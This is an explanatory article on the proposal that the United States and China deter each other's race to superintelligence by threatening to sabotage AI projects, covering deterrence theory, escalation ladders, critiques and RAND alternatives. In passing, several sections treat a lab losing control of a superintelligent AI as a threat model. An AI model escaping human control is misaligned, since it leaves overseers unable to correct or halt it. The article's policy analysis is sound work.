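# Mutual sabotage deterrence between the United States and China when each expects the first to reach AGI to win

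## The race to superintelligence and the basic ideas of deterrence

Mutual sabotage deterrence is a proposed way for rival states to restrain each other in developing advanced artificial intelligence. Each government refrains from trying to gain dominance because it expects the other to notice the attempt and sabotage it. The proposal is hardest to apply when two rivals distrust each other and each believes that whoever reaches the most powerful AI first will win permanently. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that shared vulnerability to sabotage could hold such rivals back, a condition they named mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time.

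The two rivals, the United States and China, lead the development of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). In late November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, the best American model scored 65 on a widely used index of general ability and the best Chinese model scored 47, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. No binding agreement between the two governments limits that development. By early December 2026 they had an understanding about human involvement in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that it appears in no written statement from the talks. They also had a promise of "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* had no details of it.

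### Why being first might matter

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Definitions differ on how much work counts and how well the AI must do it, so two governments could disagree about whether the same system has reached AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. However, the Trump administration now prefers "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* explains. An American official who speaks of a deal on super intelligence may therefore mean a deal about ordinary AI.

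The first-wins belief is that the first state to reach AGI or superintelligence gains a decisive and lasting advantage over all others. The usual argument for it starts from AI that does AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, Chinese models score about as well today as American ones did six and a half months ago. A rival can tolerate a gap of that size at the ordinary pace. But if the leader reaches the tenfold pace six months before the follower, it will have made five years of progress by the time the follower starts, possibly including progress in weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues fear this could end in a "strategic monopoly",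 in which one state is so powerful that the fate of the others depends on its will, and they compare it to the conquistadors' position against the Aztecs. A government that takes this seriously can fear subjugation even by a rival with no present plan to conquer anyone, since nothing would stop the rival from changing its mind later.

A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state even if the rival lost control of it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it, and could then undermine its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone.

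The compounding argument has weak points. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and research also needs chips, electricity and experiments that take time, so the gains could level off early. A follower can also copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies closely, for instance by training on their models' outputs or reusing methods they have already proved. On that estimate, the leader's progress also speeds up its pursuer, and a lead would compound only if the leader kept its best systems and methods at home. Still, a government can act on the belief that the first to reach AGI wins, whether or not it is true, and deterrence depends on what governments expect.

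### How deterrence works

Deterrence discourages an act by making the actor expect to lose by it. Deterrence by punishment threatens enough harm in return that even a successful act would leave the actor worse off. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* gives the example of a parked car. Cameras, anti-theft devices and an empty back seat deter a thief by denial, while the prospect of prison deters by punishment. Between armies, punishment has often meant threatening to destroy the enemy's cities and industry, while denial has meant convincing the enemy that it will not reach its goals on the battlefield, according to the Atlantic Council's (2021) account of the scholarly literature.

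The encyclopedia article *Deterrence theory* puts the reasoning into an inequality. Deterrence holds when

p × C > q × B

where p is the probability that the deterring state carries out its threat, C is the cost to the challenger if it does, q is the probability that the challenger's act succeeds, and B is what success would be worth. Punishment raises C and denial lowers q. Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, starts from the same division and asks how a state should split its military resources between the two.

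Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prize is worth 100 and the challenger has a 0.6 chance of getting it, for an expected gain of 60. A penalty of 80 deters only if the challenger thinks it more than 75 per cent likely. If the prize doubles, the expected gain is 120, and a penalty of 80 fails even when it is certain. The deterring state must then either find a penalty above 120 or push the challenger's chance of success below 0.4. Believing that the first to reach AGI wins amounts to believing that the prize, B, is enormous. The belief also changes what a state expects if it holds back, which the inequality leaves out. A government that thinks restraint means living under a rival's superintelligence may accept penalties that it would never risk for a mere gain.

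The p in the inequality is the threat's credibility, as the challenger estimates it. A credible threat requires both the capability to carry it out and the resolve to do so. Resolve is often the harder part, because carrying out a threat usually hurts the one who made it. A parent who threatens to cancel the family holiday is clearly able to do it, but the children may correctly guess that the parent wants the holiday too.

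A threat also needs a trigger, or red line, which is a development that a state says or implies it would answer with force or sabotage. Some red lines are clearer than others. The American Interest's *the case for deterrence by denial* (2015) contrasts a defence strong enough to stop an invader with a "tripwire", a small force placed so that an attack on it will set off retaliation. The first kind of defence leaves little room to misread the trigger, since fighting starts on contact with the invading army. An AI project crosses no border, so a red line drawn at some stage of AI research would depend on how each side interprets what goes on inside the other's laboratories, and on both sides defining that stage in the same way.

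Finally, the threat must be common knowledge, meaning that both sides know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. The higher levels matter in a crisis. Suppose state A can retaliate against an attack by B. If B does not know this, the threat does not deter B. If B knows it but A is unsure that B does, A may expect an attack that is not coming and put its forces on alert. If B cannot tell whether A has been reassured, B has to worry about A's alert and may ready its own forces, which moves the two states closer to fighting even though neither wants to. Public declarations, treaties and inspections help because each side sees the other receive the same information. Hendrycks and colleagues include this condition in their proposal, writing that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, or one side may misread an act of sabotage and escalate unnecessarily.

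### Mutual assured destruction

The proposal is modeled on nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being struck first. This ability to retaliate, called second-strike capability, depends less on how many weapons a state has than on how many would survive an attack. If a state keeps 1,000 warheads on known airfields, a surprise attack might destroy them all, so its enemy has a reason to strike first, and the state has a reason to fire early in a crisis before it loses them. If it instead keeps 100 warheads on submarines that the enemy cannot find, the enemy gains nothing by striking first, because those 100 are enough to destroy its cities, and the state no longer needs to fire early.

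This logic made defences dangerous. If the enemy could destroy 900 warheads on the ground and then shoot down 95 of the remaining 100, the second strike would shrink to five and the temptation to attack would return. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this point in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited their missile defences and deliberately left them exposed to each other. Hendrycks and colleagues think advanced AI might produce "superweapons", including sensors that make the oceans transparent and reveal submarines, systems that find every mobile missile launcher, and a missile shield that works. Any of these could take away a rival's second strike. No one has built any of them, and the American attempt in the 1980s to build a shield against Soviet missiles failed.

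Mutual assured destruction (MAD) can work between rivals who neither trust each other nor share beliefs. An American president in 1975 did not have to believe anything Moscow said about peace, or agree with Soviet leaders about economics, religion or the direction of history. It was enough that each side wanted to survive and could see that the other's submarines would outlast an attack. Relying on a promise would have meant judging the character of the person who made it, but the submarines were a threat whatever anyone promised. MAD does require leaders who care about their country's survival, and some confidence about who launched an attack. The threat to retaliate also has a credibility problem, since a state whose cities are already in ruins gains nothing by destroying the attacker's. Nuclear powers have lived with this because no attacker could be sure that the victim would hold back.

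The United States, China and Russia agree on little, but in November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* calls the language modest and points out that New START, the treaty with binding limits on American and Russian strategic forces, had expired in February, while China has barely any agreements with Washington to reduce nuclear risks. The declaration is not binding, but in it the three leaders jointly acknowledged the restraint that their arsenals already impose.

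### Preventive attack and retaliation

MAD relies on the threat of retaliation, which is a response to an attack that has already happened. A preventive attack is made on a rival that is not attacking, to stop it from becoming stronger later. A shopkeeper who breaks a man's window because he has just broken hers is retaliating. If she burns down a half-built shop across the street because it would take her customers next year, she is acting preventively.

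States have faced the same choice before. In the early 1960s, as China worked towards its first atomic bomb, the United States seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme. China had not attacked any American city, but Washington worried about what it could do once it had a bomb. The United States held off, China tested its bomb in 1964, and the two countries have lived with each other's nuclear weapons since. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this episode as a precedent for the temptation that AI might create.

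A state has a motive for preventive attack when it expects to grow weaker relative to its rival with every year it waits. A state that believes the first to reach AGI will win would expect its chance to act to disappear very quickly. Sabotaging an AI project that has not yet harmed anyone would be preventive in this sense. The proposal therefore uses the threat of preventive attack to deter a rival from building something, whereas the nuclear threat deters a rival from firing.

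### Two meanings of shared beliefs

People who discuss cooperation between the United States and China often say that it would need shared beliefs about AI. This can mean agreement about what AI will do, including when AGI will arrive, whether anyone can control it, and whether the first state to have it wins. It can also mean agreement that both sides are vulnerable, so that each accepts that the other could disable its AI project and knows that the other accepts the same.

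Washington and Beijing could agree that the first to reach AGI wins without agreeing that their AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, and the reverse is also possible. Agreeing that the first wins would make matters worse, because it would give both a reason to race. They might instead disagree completely about what AI will do, with one government expecting it to transform the world and the other expecting a useful office tool, and still both see that large data centres are easy to attack. Agreement about vulnerability is easier to reach in principle, because it concerns buildings, power lines and networks that exist now. The belief that the first wins is a forecast about machines that nobody has built, and a government can hold it privately without any outward sign. For deterrence to be mutual, each government must believe its own project is vulnerable. If China thinks its project is exposed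 while the United States thinks its own is safe, only China has a reason to hold back.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the second meaning when they write that "all that is necessary is that states collectively recognize their strategic situation". If they are right, vulnerability would restrain the two governments even if both still believed that the first to AGI wins, much as Washington and Moscow each still believed that history was on its side.

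A Soviet planner in the 1970s had little reason to expect his country to escape its vulnerability soon, and the missile defence treaty made escape even less likely. By contrast, the belief that the first to reach AGI wins, taken seriously, includes the expectation that the winner will be able to escape vulnerability by protecting its own systems and disarming everyone else's. A government could therefore sincerely and publicly agree that its AI project is vulnerable today, and race even harder to end that vulnerability.

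## The proposal to deter by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a government racing to escape its vulnerability would fail, because its rivals would disable its project first. This argument is one of three parts of *Superintelligence Strategy*. The other two concern keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive in chips, weapons and the wider economy. The paper partly responds to the idea of an American "Manhattan Project", in which the United States would extend its lead, build superintelligence first and then dictate terms to everyone else.

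### The argument step by step

The argument starts from a state that watches a rival approach superintelligence. The rival may lose control of its AI or use it to dominate others, and since either outcome threatens the watcher's survival, its leaders do not have to work out which is more likely. A promise of peaceful use would not help either. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, remark that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance of that kind. (Adam Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety.)

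Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the watching state will disable the project rather than wait. They think it can because frontier AI depends on huge, expensive and conspicuous data centres that are hard to protect. The would-be leader can follow the same reasoning, so it must expect to lose its project before finishing it. A bid for dominance then looks like a waste of money, so the state does not make one. Any state with good spies and hackers can sabotage a rival that pulls ahead, so the restraint applies to all of them.

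Hendrycks's *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a LessWrong post that accompanied the paper, predicts that if Washington started a Manhattan Project in the desert, rivals would easily find the data centres. Many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival countries, and many others would fail to get a security clearance. Protecting the project's secrets from a determined superpower would take so much time and money that American AI would become less competitive. In a podcast interview, transcribed in *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks added that satellites would spot the building site and people would notice several hundred leading researchers going missing. Beijing would therefore learn of the project early and have years to act against it.

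*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, restates the argument for the United States and China and shows that it depends on two preferences. China must prefer the risk of war to American domination, or its threat is empty, and the United States must prefer slowing its own AI development to a war with China, or it will keep racing. Hendrycks and colleagues write mostly about the watching state's motive, but the leading state's preference matters just as much and is less certain, because a state that believes the first to reach AGI wins may see slowing down as the first step towards defeat.

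The belief that the first state to reach AGI will win tempts states to race, but it also helps make the threat of sabotage credible. A government that expects AGI to be a useful office tool has no reason to risk a confrontation over another state's data centre, and a rival that knows this has no reason to worry. A government that expects the first state to win has a very strong reason to act. A supporter of the proposal, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, added that the danger lies in the gap between two states' capabilities, not in how capable either one is. If both were confident that the gap would stay small throughout, neither would have much reason to sabotage the other.

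The gap could widen suddenly in an intelligence recursion, in which fully autonomous AIs design the next generation of AIs. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this the activity most worth deterring. They would not try to deter ordinary AI development, and Hendrycks said in the interview that the United States and China could keep competing in robotics, AI chips and drones.

The proposal's main attraction for two governments that distrust each other is that it requires little of them. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the dynamic stabilises relations "without lengthy treaty negotiations", since states only have to recognise their situation. Neither government would have to take the other's word for anything or disclose what it thinks AGI will do. A LessWrong reader saw a big selling point in governments having to believe only that superintelligence is possible, not that it is hard to control.

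Hendrycks and colleagues regard the standoff as temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja say the aim is to hold off destabilising projects "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify. In the interview Hendrycks suggested that states might eventually permit superintelligence under more agreeable conditions, such as a multilateral project or a clear agreement to share the benefits, though he placed this much later. A short standoff is easier to sustain than a permanent one. But a government that believes the first to reach AGI wins will also think about its position when the standoff ends, and may spend the intervening years preparing.

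### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a list of steps, from mild to severe, that rivals may take in a confrontation. The ladder Hendrycks and colleagues describe begins with espionage, in which intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building and how far along it is. Espionage damages nothing, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that agencies need little excuse for it, since spying on rivals is their job even when the stakes are low. Hendrycks called the United States "basically an open book" to China in AI, and said the United States should get better at monitoring projects abroad.

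The next step is covert sabotage, which degrades a project without revealing who is responsible, or even that sabotage occurred. This delays the rival with little diplomatic damage, but the rival may learn nothing from it. A government that thinks its training run (the long computation that produces a model) failed by accident will start another.

An overt cyberattack disrupts the project and lets the victim know that somebody objects to it. The next step up is a physical strike on a data centre. Hendrycks called such strikes "pretty needless" in the interview because he thinks states can stop a data centre by less violent means. At the top of the ladder, a state threatens or attacks things its rival values outside AI.

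A graduated list makes the threat easier to believe. If a state could only ignore a rival's project or bomb it, the rival could reasonably expect to be ignored. A state that can start with a small step is more likely to act, and each step gives the rival a chance to stop before the next.

However, this works only if both sides rank the steps in the same order. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of when the United States might use nuclear weapons, allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese planners might consider a cyberattack on an American data centre a moderate step, while American planners considered it one of the most severe.

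### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that mutual vulnerability exists by default, but that accidents, panic or new technology could upset it. They therefore propose measures to maintain it, much as the United States and the Soviet Union protected their nuclear balance by limiting missile defences.

The first measure is for governments to tell each other in advance which AI projects they could not tolerate and how they might respond. A state that suffered a cyberattack on one data centre could then recognise it as an attempt to stop a particular AI project, instead of fearing that it was the start of a war.

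States would also refrain from hardening, which means protecting AI projects against sabotage by burying, dispersing, concealing or securing them. When a state starts to harden a project, its rivals have to decide whether to strike before the defences are complete. Hendrycks and colleagues think that even a rumour of hardening could cause alarm, and they favour formal understandings against it. The supporter who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that a government might enforce this restraint alone, by threatening to sabotage any large underground data centre that a rival began to build.

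This restraint covers defences against other great powers, but not defences against thieves and terrorists. In his LessWrong post, Hendrycks recommends security good enough to stop non-state attackers and disloyal insiders, and calls security against superpowers a daunting task that is arguably much less crucial. One reader doubted that security could stay at that level, because ordinary improvements in software and hardware would strengthen it. Security companies will sell the best protection they can make, and AI companies have commercial reasons to buy it. Governments might therefore have to hold back security work that nobody intends as a hostile act in order to keep projects vulnerable to sabotage.

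Placing data centres far from cities would limit the harm from sabotage. Hendrycks compared this to "city avoidance" in nuclear strategy, the practice of aiming missiles at military bases instead of cities. An attack on a remote site damages only the project. If a data centre shares its electricity supply with a city, an attack on that supply also hurts the residents, and their government will find it much harder not to respond.

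States also need to tell destabilising projects from ordinary uses of AI. The same kinds of chips can run a chatbot for millions of customers or an attempt at an intelligence recursion, and a state that cannot tell the two apart may attack the wrong facility. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use their ability to sabotage as leverage to demand transparency from each other. Hendrycks cited the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent. Under that treaty, former Cold War rivals gave up some secrecy for the sake of stability by allowing unarmed observation flights over their territory.

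On-site inspections would add to this. Inspectors might learn industrial or military secrets, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having AIs examine a project's code and report only whether it complies with the agreed limits. They call such inspectors "speculative but increasingly plausible". Joint off-switches would go further by giving rivals a shared way to halt a project without attacking it.

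The last measure is to keep large stocks of advanced chips away from rogue states and terrorists. Deterrence needs opponents who have something to lose and take that into account, and Hendrycks argues that non-state actors cannot be reliably deterred. He thinks the great powers would cooperate on this out of self-interest, just as the United States wants Russia to keep track of its own bomb-making material. His suggestions include detailed records of who owns which chips, stricter enforcement of export controls and physical inspections of data centres.

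These measures complicate the claim that states need only recognise their situation. A government can choose where to build its data centres and announce its red lines on its own, but it needs a rival's consent to inspect the rival's laboratory or install a joint off-switch. Hendrycks and Khoja later acknowledged this difference, writing that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties while "more stable forms include verification and enforcement". They go further about the race to superintelligence in general, saying that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and take no cooperative measures. They also say their proposals would increase stability whether or not states cooperate, because threats would make rivals more careful. These two statements are compatible, but together they suggest that recognition alone would produce a tense standoff, and that a safe one would need some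 form of agreement.

### Description and recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that AI projects are vulnerable and that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states, and they predict that those states will respond with sabotage. They also give policy advice, asking governments to clarify the escalation ladder, leave projects exposed, build in remote places and control chips.

The central prediction is stated more strongly in some places than in others. According to the paper's abstract, MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers. According to the LessWrong post, the world is "already approaching" it, and threatened states "may" sabotage competing projects. Two weeks later, on the podcast, Hendrycks said he was describing "where the world might be at later". He did not think Beijing was paying attention to the idea. He expected officials to come round to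 it as AI advanced and more of them accepted that AI might transform the world within the decade. In this most cautious version, MAIM will describe the world once governments take superintelligence seriously, and how much it describes the world now remains open.

Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurs the two kinds of claim, and chose to assess it as a prediction. To a LessWrong reader who admired the paper overall, it seemed to present what its writers wanted as bound to happen, in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. The blurring is hard to avoid in deterrence because a prediction can help bring about what it predicts. If American officials come to believe that China will sabotage any bid for dominance, that belief may restrain them even if no Chinese planner has ever considered sabotage.

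The supporter who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article agreed that the paper could have been clearer, and separated its description from its recommendation more cleanly. The description is that states can already watch and cripple each other's large AI projects, and have reason to do so when a rival threatens to pull far ahead. The recommendation is to preserve this vulnerability as circumstances change, for example if AI development comes to need fewer large data centres or moves behind better security.

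The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's organisation, is campaigning for the proposal and has urged policymakers to "put this strategy into action". Hendrycks and colleagues deny in their paper that they advocate attacks. This is accurate in that they hope the threat will make attacks unnecessary, but they do advocate preparing for them. In the interview Hendrycks said it would make sense for the United States to develop cyberattacks against foreign data centres, so that the threat would be credible and nobody would need to resort to missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja defend the threat as legitimate. When Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND called it "unilateral and coercive", the two replied that the coercion comes from the state that seeks total dominance, and that its rivals are defending themselves.

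### Seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work

Wildeford and Delaney test the prediction by asking what made mutual assured destruction work. They identify seven conditions and doubt that MAIM fully meets any of them.

| Condition | With nuclear weapons | With MAIM, according to Wildeford and Delaney |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | The launch of a nuclear weapon | No. AI progresses gradually, and no single step is unmistakable. |
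| Visibility | States can see missiles coming in time to react. | No. A state might conceal or disperse its project, and outsiders may misjudge what its AI can do. |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked. | No. AI could imitate another country's methods, or act without a clear operator. |
| Survival of the ability to retaliate | Enough weapons outlast a first strike. | Unclear. Nobody knows whether future AI attacks could break a state's defences. |
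| Success of the retaliation | The attacker cannot intercept it. | Unclear. A state could rebuild its data centres or move its training elsewhere. |
| Difficulty of losing control | The weapons do nothing until someone launches them. | Unclear. Advanced AI might escape human control. |
| Mutual understanding | Each side knows that all of this holds. | No. Governments do not yet act on MAIM. |

Some of these verdicts matter more than others. Wildeford and Delaney discuss attribution and the survival of the ability to retaliate in relation to attacks that a country might carry out with AI, but MAIM concerns attacks on AI projects. The supporter who commented on their article made this point, and added that a missile attack would be easy to attribute anyway. The possibility of losing control counts against using AI as a weapon to keep the peace, but Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as one of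 the motives for sabotage. That possibility would alarm even a state's allies, who have nothing to fear from its victory.

The conditions about red lines, visibility and success are more damaging, because a state has to know when to sabotage a project and succeed when it tries. Visibility has drawn particular criticism, including Jason Ross Arnold's AI Frontiers article *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. On red lines, a commenter who wrote as one of the paper's co-authors replied to Wildeford and Delaney that an intelligence recursion would probably take months and that rivals could detect it. Nobody has yet been able to test this claim.

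Governments can develop mutual understanding, which was missing in March 2025 because the idea of deterrence by sabotage was new. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to most people in 1930.

### Prevention instead of retaliation

In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the comparison is the wrong test, because MAIM relies on stopping a project early rather than on retaliation. They liken it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call this preemption, though it fits the usual meaning of a preventive attack. They would answer that a rival close to superintelligence is already an imminent threat. If they are right, two of the seven conditions drop out. A state that acts first does not need weapons that can survive an attack. It also does not need the victim to know who was responsible, because the prospect of losing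 the project discourages the attempt either way.

This answer succeeds against the two conditions as Wildeford and Delaney stated them. A state's ability to sabotage is also more likely to survive an attack on its AI project than a missile is to survive an attack on its silo, because the spies, hackers and missiles it would use are not kept in its data centres. This could change if cyberattacks came to depend on the most advanced AI, because a state that lost its best systems would then lose part of its ability to respond.

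Attribution still matters, however, because Hendrycks and Khoja also want sabotage to communicate. They write that where other communication has failed, "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed". If the United States cannot tell whether China, Russia or a software fault ruined its training run, it does not know whose line it has crossed or how to avoid crossing it again, and it may blame the wrong country. Russia has its own motive, since according to Hendrycks and Khoja, states with weak AI programmes may be the most tempted to use force. Hendrycks and colleagues want a clear escalation ladder so that victims do not misread sabotage, but a victim can hardly interpret it correctly without knowing who did it. An anonymous attack can delay a project, but the rest of the proposal works better if states know who is threatening them.

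Moving from retaliation to prevention also makes some of the remaining conditions harder to meet. A state that threatens to retaliate can wait until missiles are on their way, when little doubt remains about the attack. A state that threatens prevention has to judge its rival's research from outside, while it is still under way, and without knowing how long it has to act. It may attack a harmless project if it acts too early, and if it believes that the first to reach AGI wins, it expects to lose everything by acting too late. The chance of success also matters more for prevention. A nuclear power that loses most of its arsenal can still destroy a few cities, which is enough to deter, but a saboteur that hits nine of a rival's ten data centres may have left the important one running.

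Hendrycks and Khoja argue more generally against the comparison that nuclear deterrence has lasted even though its assumptions were often strained. That is fair, and it means a theory can fail several of Wildeford and Delaney's tests without being useless. But it doesn't show how much strain MAIM could bear, since nobody has tried it.

Rehman and colleagues had objected that the threat of sabotage might not deter a state, because halting its project would leave it about as badly off as having the project sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to race regardless. Other states would show how seriously they took the matter by applying increasing pressure. If they tied the severest threats to an intelligence recursion, the rival would have a reason to choose less dangerous methods. It would also have to spend money on protection that it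 could otherwise spend on research. If it hardened its projects while refusing to talk, everyone would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps".

Most of these effects are plausible, and slowing a dangerous project is worth something, but they describe how states might manage a race that deterrence had failed to prevent. The last of them could also make matters worse. A government that buries its data centres for fear of sabotage looks the same from outside as one preparing to dominate the world, so rivals who treat hardening as proof of hostile intent may attack a frightened state. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt this would happen, because they do not believe any state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected such a strong response. They may be right about most governments, but they offer less reason to think so about one that is convinced that, if it stops, its rival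 will reach superintelligence.

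## Rival strategies: resilience, a protected lead, or a verified halt

A government that expects to lose the AGI race permanently may attack the rival project that is about to win. Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat of such attacks to hold AI projects back. Other strategists would rather prevent the attacks, win the race despite them, or end the race by agreement.

### Protect, threaten, reassure

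In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), RAND researcher Karl Mueller sorts the ways of averting attacks on AI projects into three approaches: "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond" and "reassure and reward".

Protection is deterrence by denial. A state can intercept attacks, conceal or strengthen its facilities, or keep spare capacity so that the loss of one site does not end the project. These measures are already in place when the rival decides whether to attack, so nobody has to believe a promise or a threat. However, the state pays for them in advance, and an AI project has so many weak points, including its power supply and its staff, that guarding most of them may achieve little. Denial also fails when the rival loses little by attacking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival values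 stopping a project at 100 and that good defences have cut each attack's chance of success to 2 per cent. The expected gain of 2 would not justify a missile strike if the rival expected to lose 50 by launching it. It would justify a computer intrusion if the rival expected to lose only 1, and the rival could try again the following month.

A state can instead threaten to retaliate. Mueller points out that threatening to damage the attacker's own AI sector may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its weaker AI sector to damage its rival's stronger one. The threat therefore has to reach beyond AI, and the further it goes, the harder it is to believe. Nuclear weapons partly overcome this because even a small chance of catastrophe frightens people, but Mueller is sure that small or ambiguous attacks below some threshold carry almost no risk of a nuclear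 response. Placing likely targets near civilians could make escalation more believable, but Hendrycks and colleagues recommend placing them away from civilians.

Reassurance makes peace more attractive. Mueller recalls that Japan started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders would feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI. To reassure them, Washington could offer joint development between American and Chinese companies, be more transparent about its projects, or deliberately leave its AI infrastructure open to attack, an idea he takes from Hendrycks and colleagues. He doubts that the last would be easy, because the American AI industry is large, has a lot of spare capacity and is mostly privately owned.

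In these terms MAIM combines threats with reassurance and gives up protection against other great powers. Its rivals choose different combinations.

### Resilience and reassurance

Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics who called MAIM coercive, proposes an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. Nuclear peace depended on secure retaliation, and neither side had to keep threatening a preventive attack. MAIM would make readiness to strike first a permanent policy, which he and his colleagues had earlier warned could produce a "hair-trigger" balance. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this description when they reply that MAIM relies on prevention, not retaliation, but their reply does not settle whether a standing threat of prevention can keep the peace.

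Mazarr's strategy has four elements. The first is restraint and reassurance, in which the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. Washington could make this pledge official doctrine. It could also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it means to subjugate others, and work with Beijing on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr does not expect the pledge to remove the two governments' deep suspicion of each other, but he thinks it could support further measures.

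The second element is intelligence. The United States would learn as much as it could about foreign AI programmes, watch for misuse and loss of control, and improve its ability to identify attackers. The third is continued investment, so that no rival gains a significant lead. The last, which Mazarr considers the most important, is resilience. This includes hiding, dispersing, hardening and actively defending AI infrastructure, better protecting power grids and other essential services, training the public, and preparing to run the country when some of its systems have failed. He wants the United States to keep so many ways of retaliating that no attacker could expect to escape retaliation.

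Mazarr's strategy depends partly on changing the mind of a rival who believes that the first to reach AGI wins. He expects AI's advantages to arrive gradually and unevenly, and he thinks leaders will notice. If a leader does come to expect a sudden victory, the strategy's other elements are supposed to discourage a strike, because it would probably fail and the rival could see that it had not fallen far behind.

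A fearful government might mistake the hidden data centres and heavy investment for a bid for dominance. The pledge not to attack would be the main evidence of good intentions, but it would be least convincing when either side thought its survival was at stake. Two of the elements also work against each other if both governments adopt them, because each would want to know everything about the other's projects while concealing its own.

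Another RAND proposal depends less on how AI develops. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that expecting an overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage is itself dangerous because it drives an all-out race. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means surviving it and still being able to strike back. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. Their priority is to avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI "regardless of the course it takes", rather than to win the race or slow it, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards.

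This approach is attractive because it makes coming second less dangerous. A government that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to race recklessly or to attack. That helps only if survival is realistic, and James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same collection as Mueller, gives some grounds for thinking it is. He argues that AGI would probably not let a state destroy a well-prepared nuclear rival's weapons in a first strike, because thousands of uncertain steps would all have to succeed and nobody could test the plan beforehand. The rival could also use decoys, isolate its computer systems more strictly, or hide weapons in unexpected places. He passes on a suggestion to station missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where anti-submarine forces could not reach them. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state that came second would still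 be almost impossible to conquer.

Fearon's argument would not reassure someone who expects superintelligence to solve problems that look impossible to Fearon. He makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds on a large scale, though he considers that fanciful. He also accepts that a state rebuilding its nuclear deterrent might rush into dangerous changes.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) compares AI competition to a marathon in which states accumulate the benefits of AI, minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. He argues that a well-prepared state could overtake the one that won the initial sprint. This is a good reason for a government to invest in resilience if the competition continues after the sprint, but a government that believes the first to AGI wins permanently expects the winner to end the competition.

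Rideout could also worry a rival. American defences that neutralised China's most advanced weapons might alarm Beijing, as missile defences once alarmed Moscow. Mueller answers this kind of concern by arguing that most measures to protect AI infrastructure add little offensive power. That is true of spare generators, but countermeasures against enemy weapons are harder to classify as defensive, particularly when the same AI might improve both attack and defence.

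### A protected lead

Resilience leaves open who reaches AGI first, so a government that thinks first place decides everything would rather protect its own project and try to win. Under the strategy Wildeford and Delaney outline for the United States, Washington would harden its AI projects, make it difficult for China to tell how far they had progressed or where to strike, and commit in advance to massive retaliation for any sabotage. The case for this strategy is that MAIM would lock in the present balance of power. If AI could make the world order more liberal and democratic, an American government that accepted MAIM would be giving up that opportunity, and Americans might also see it as yielding to blackmail.

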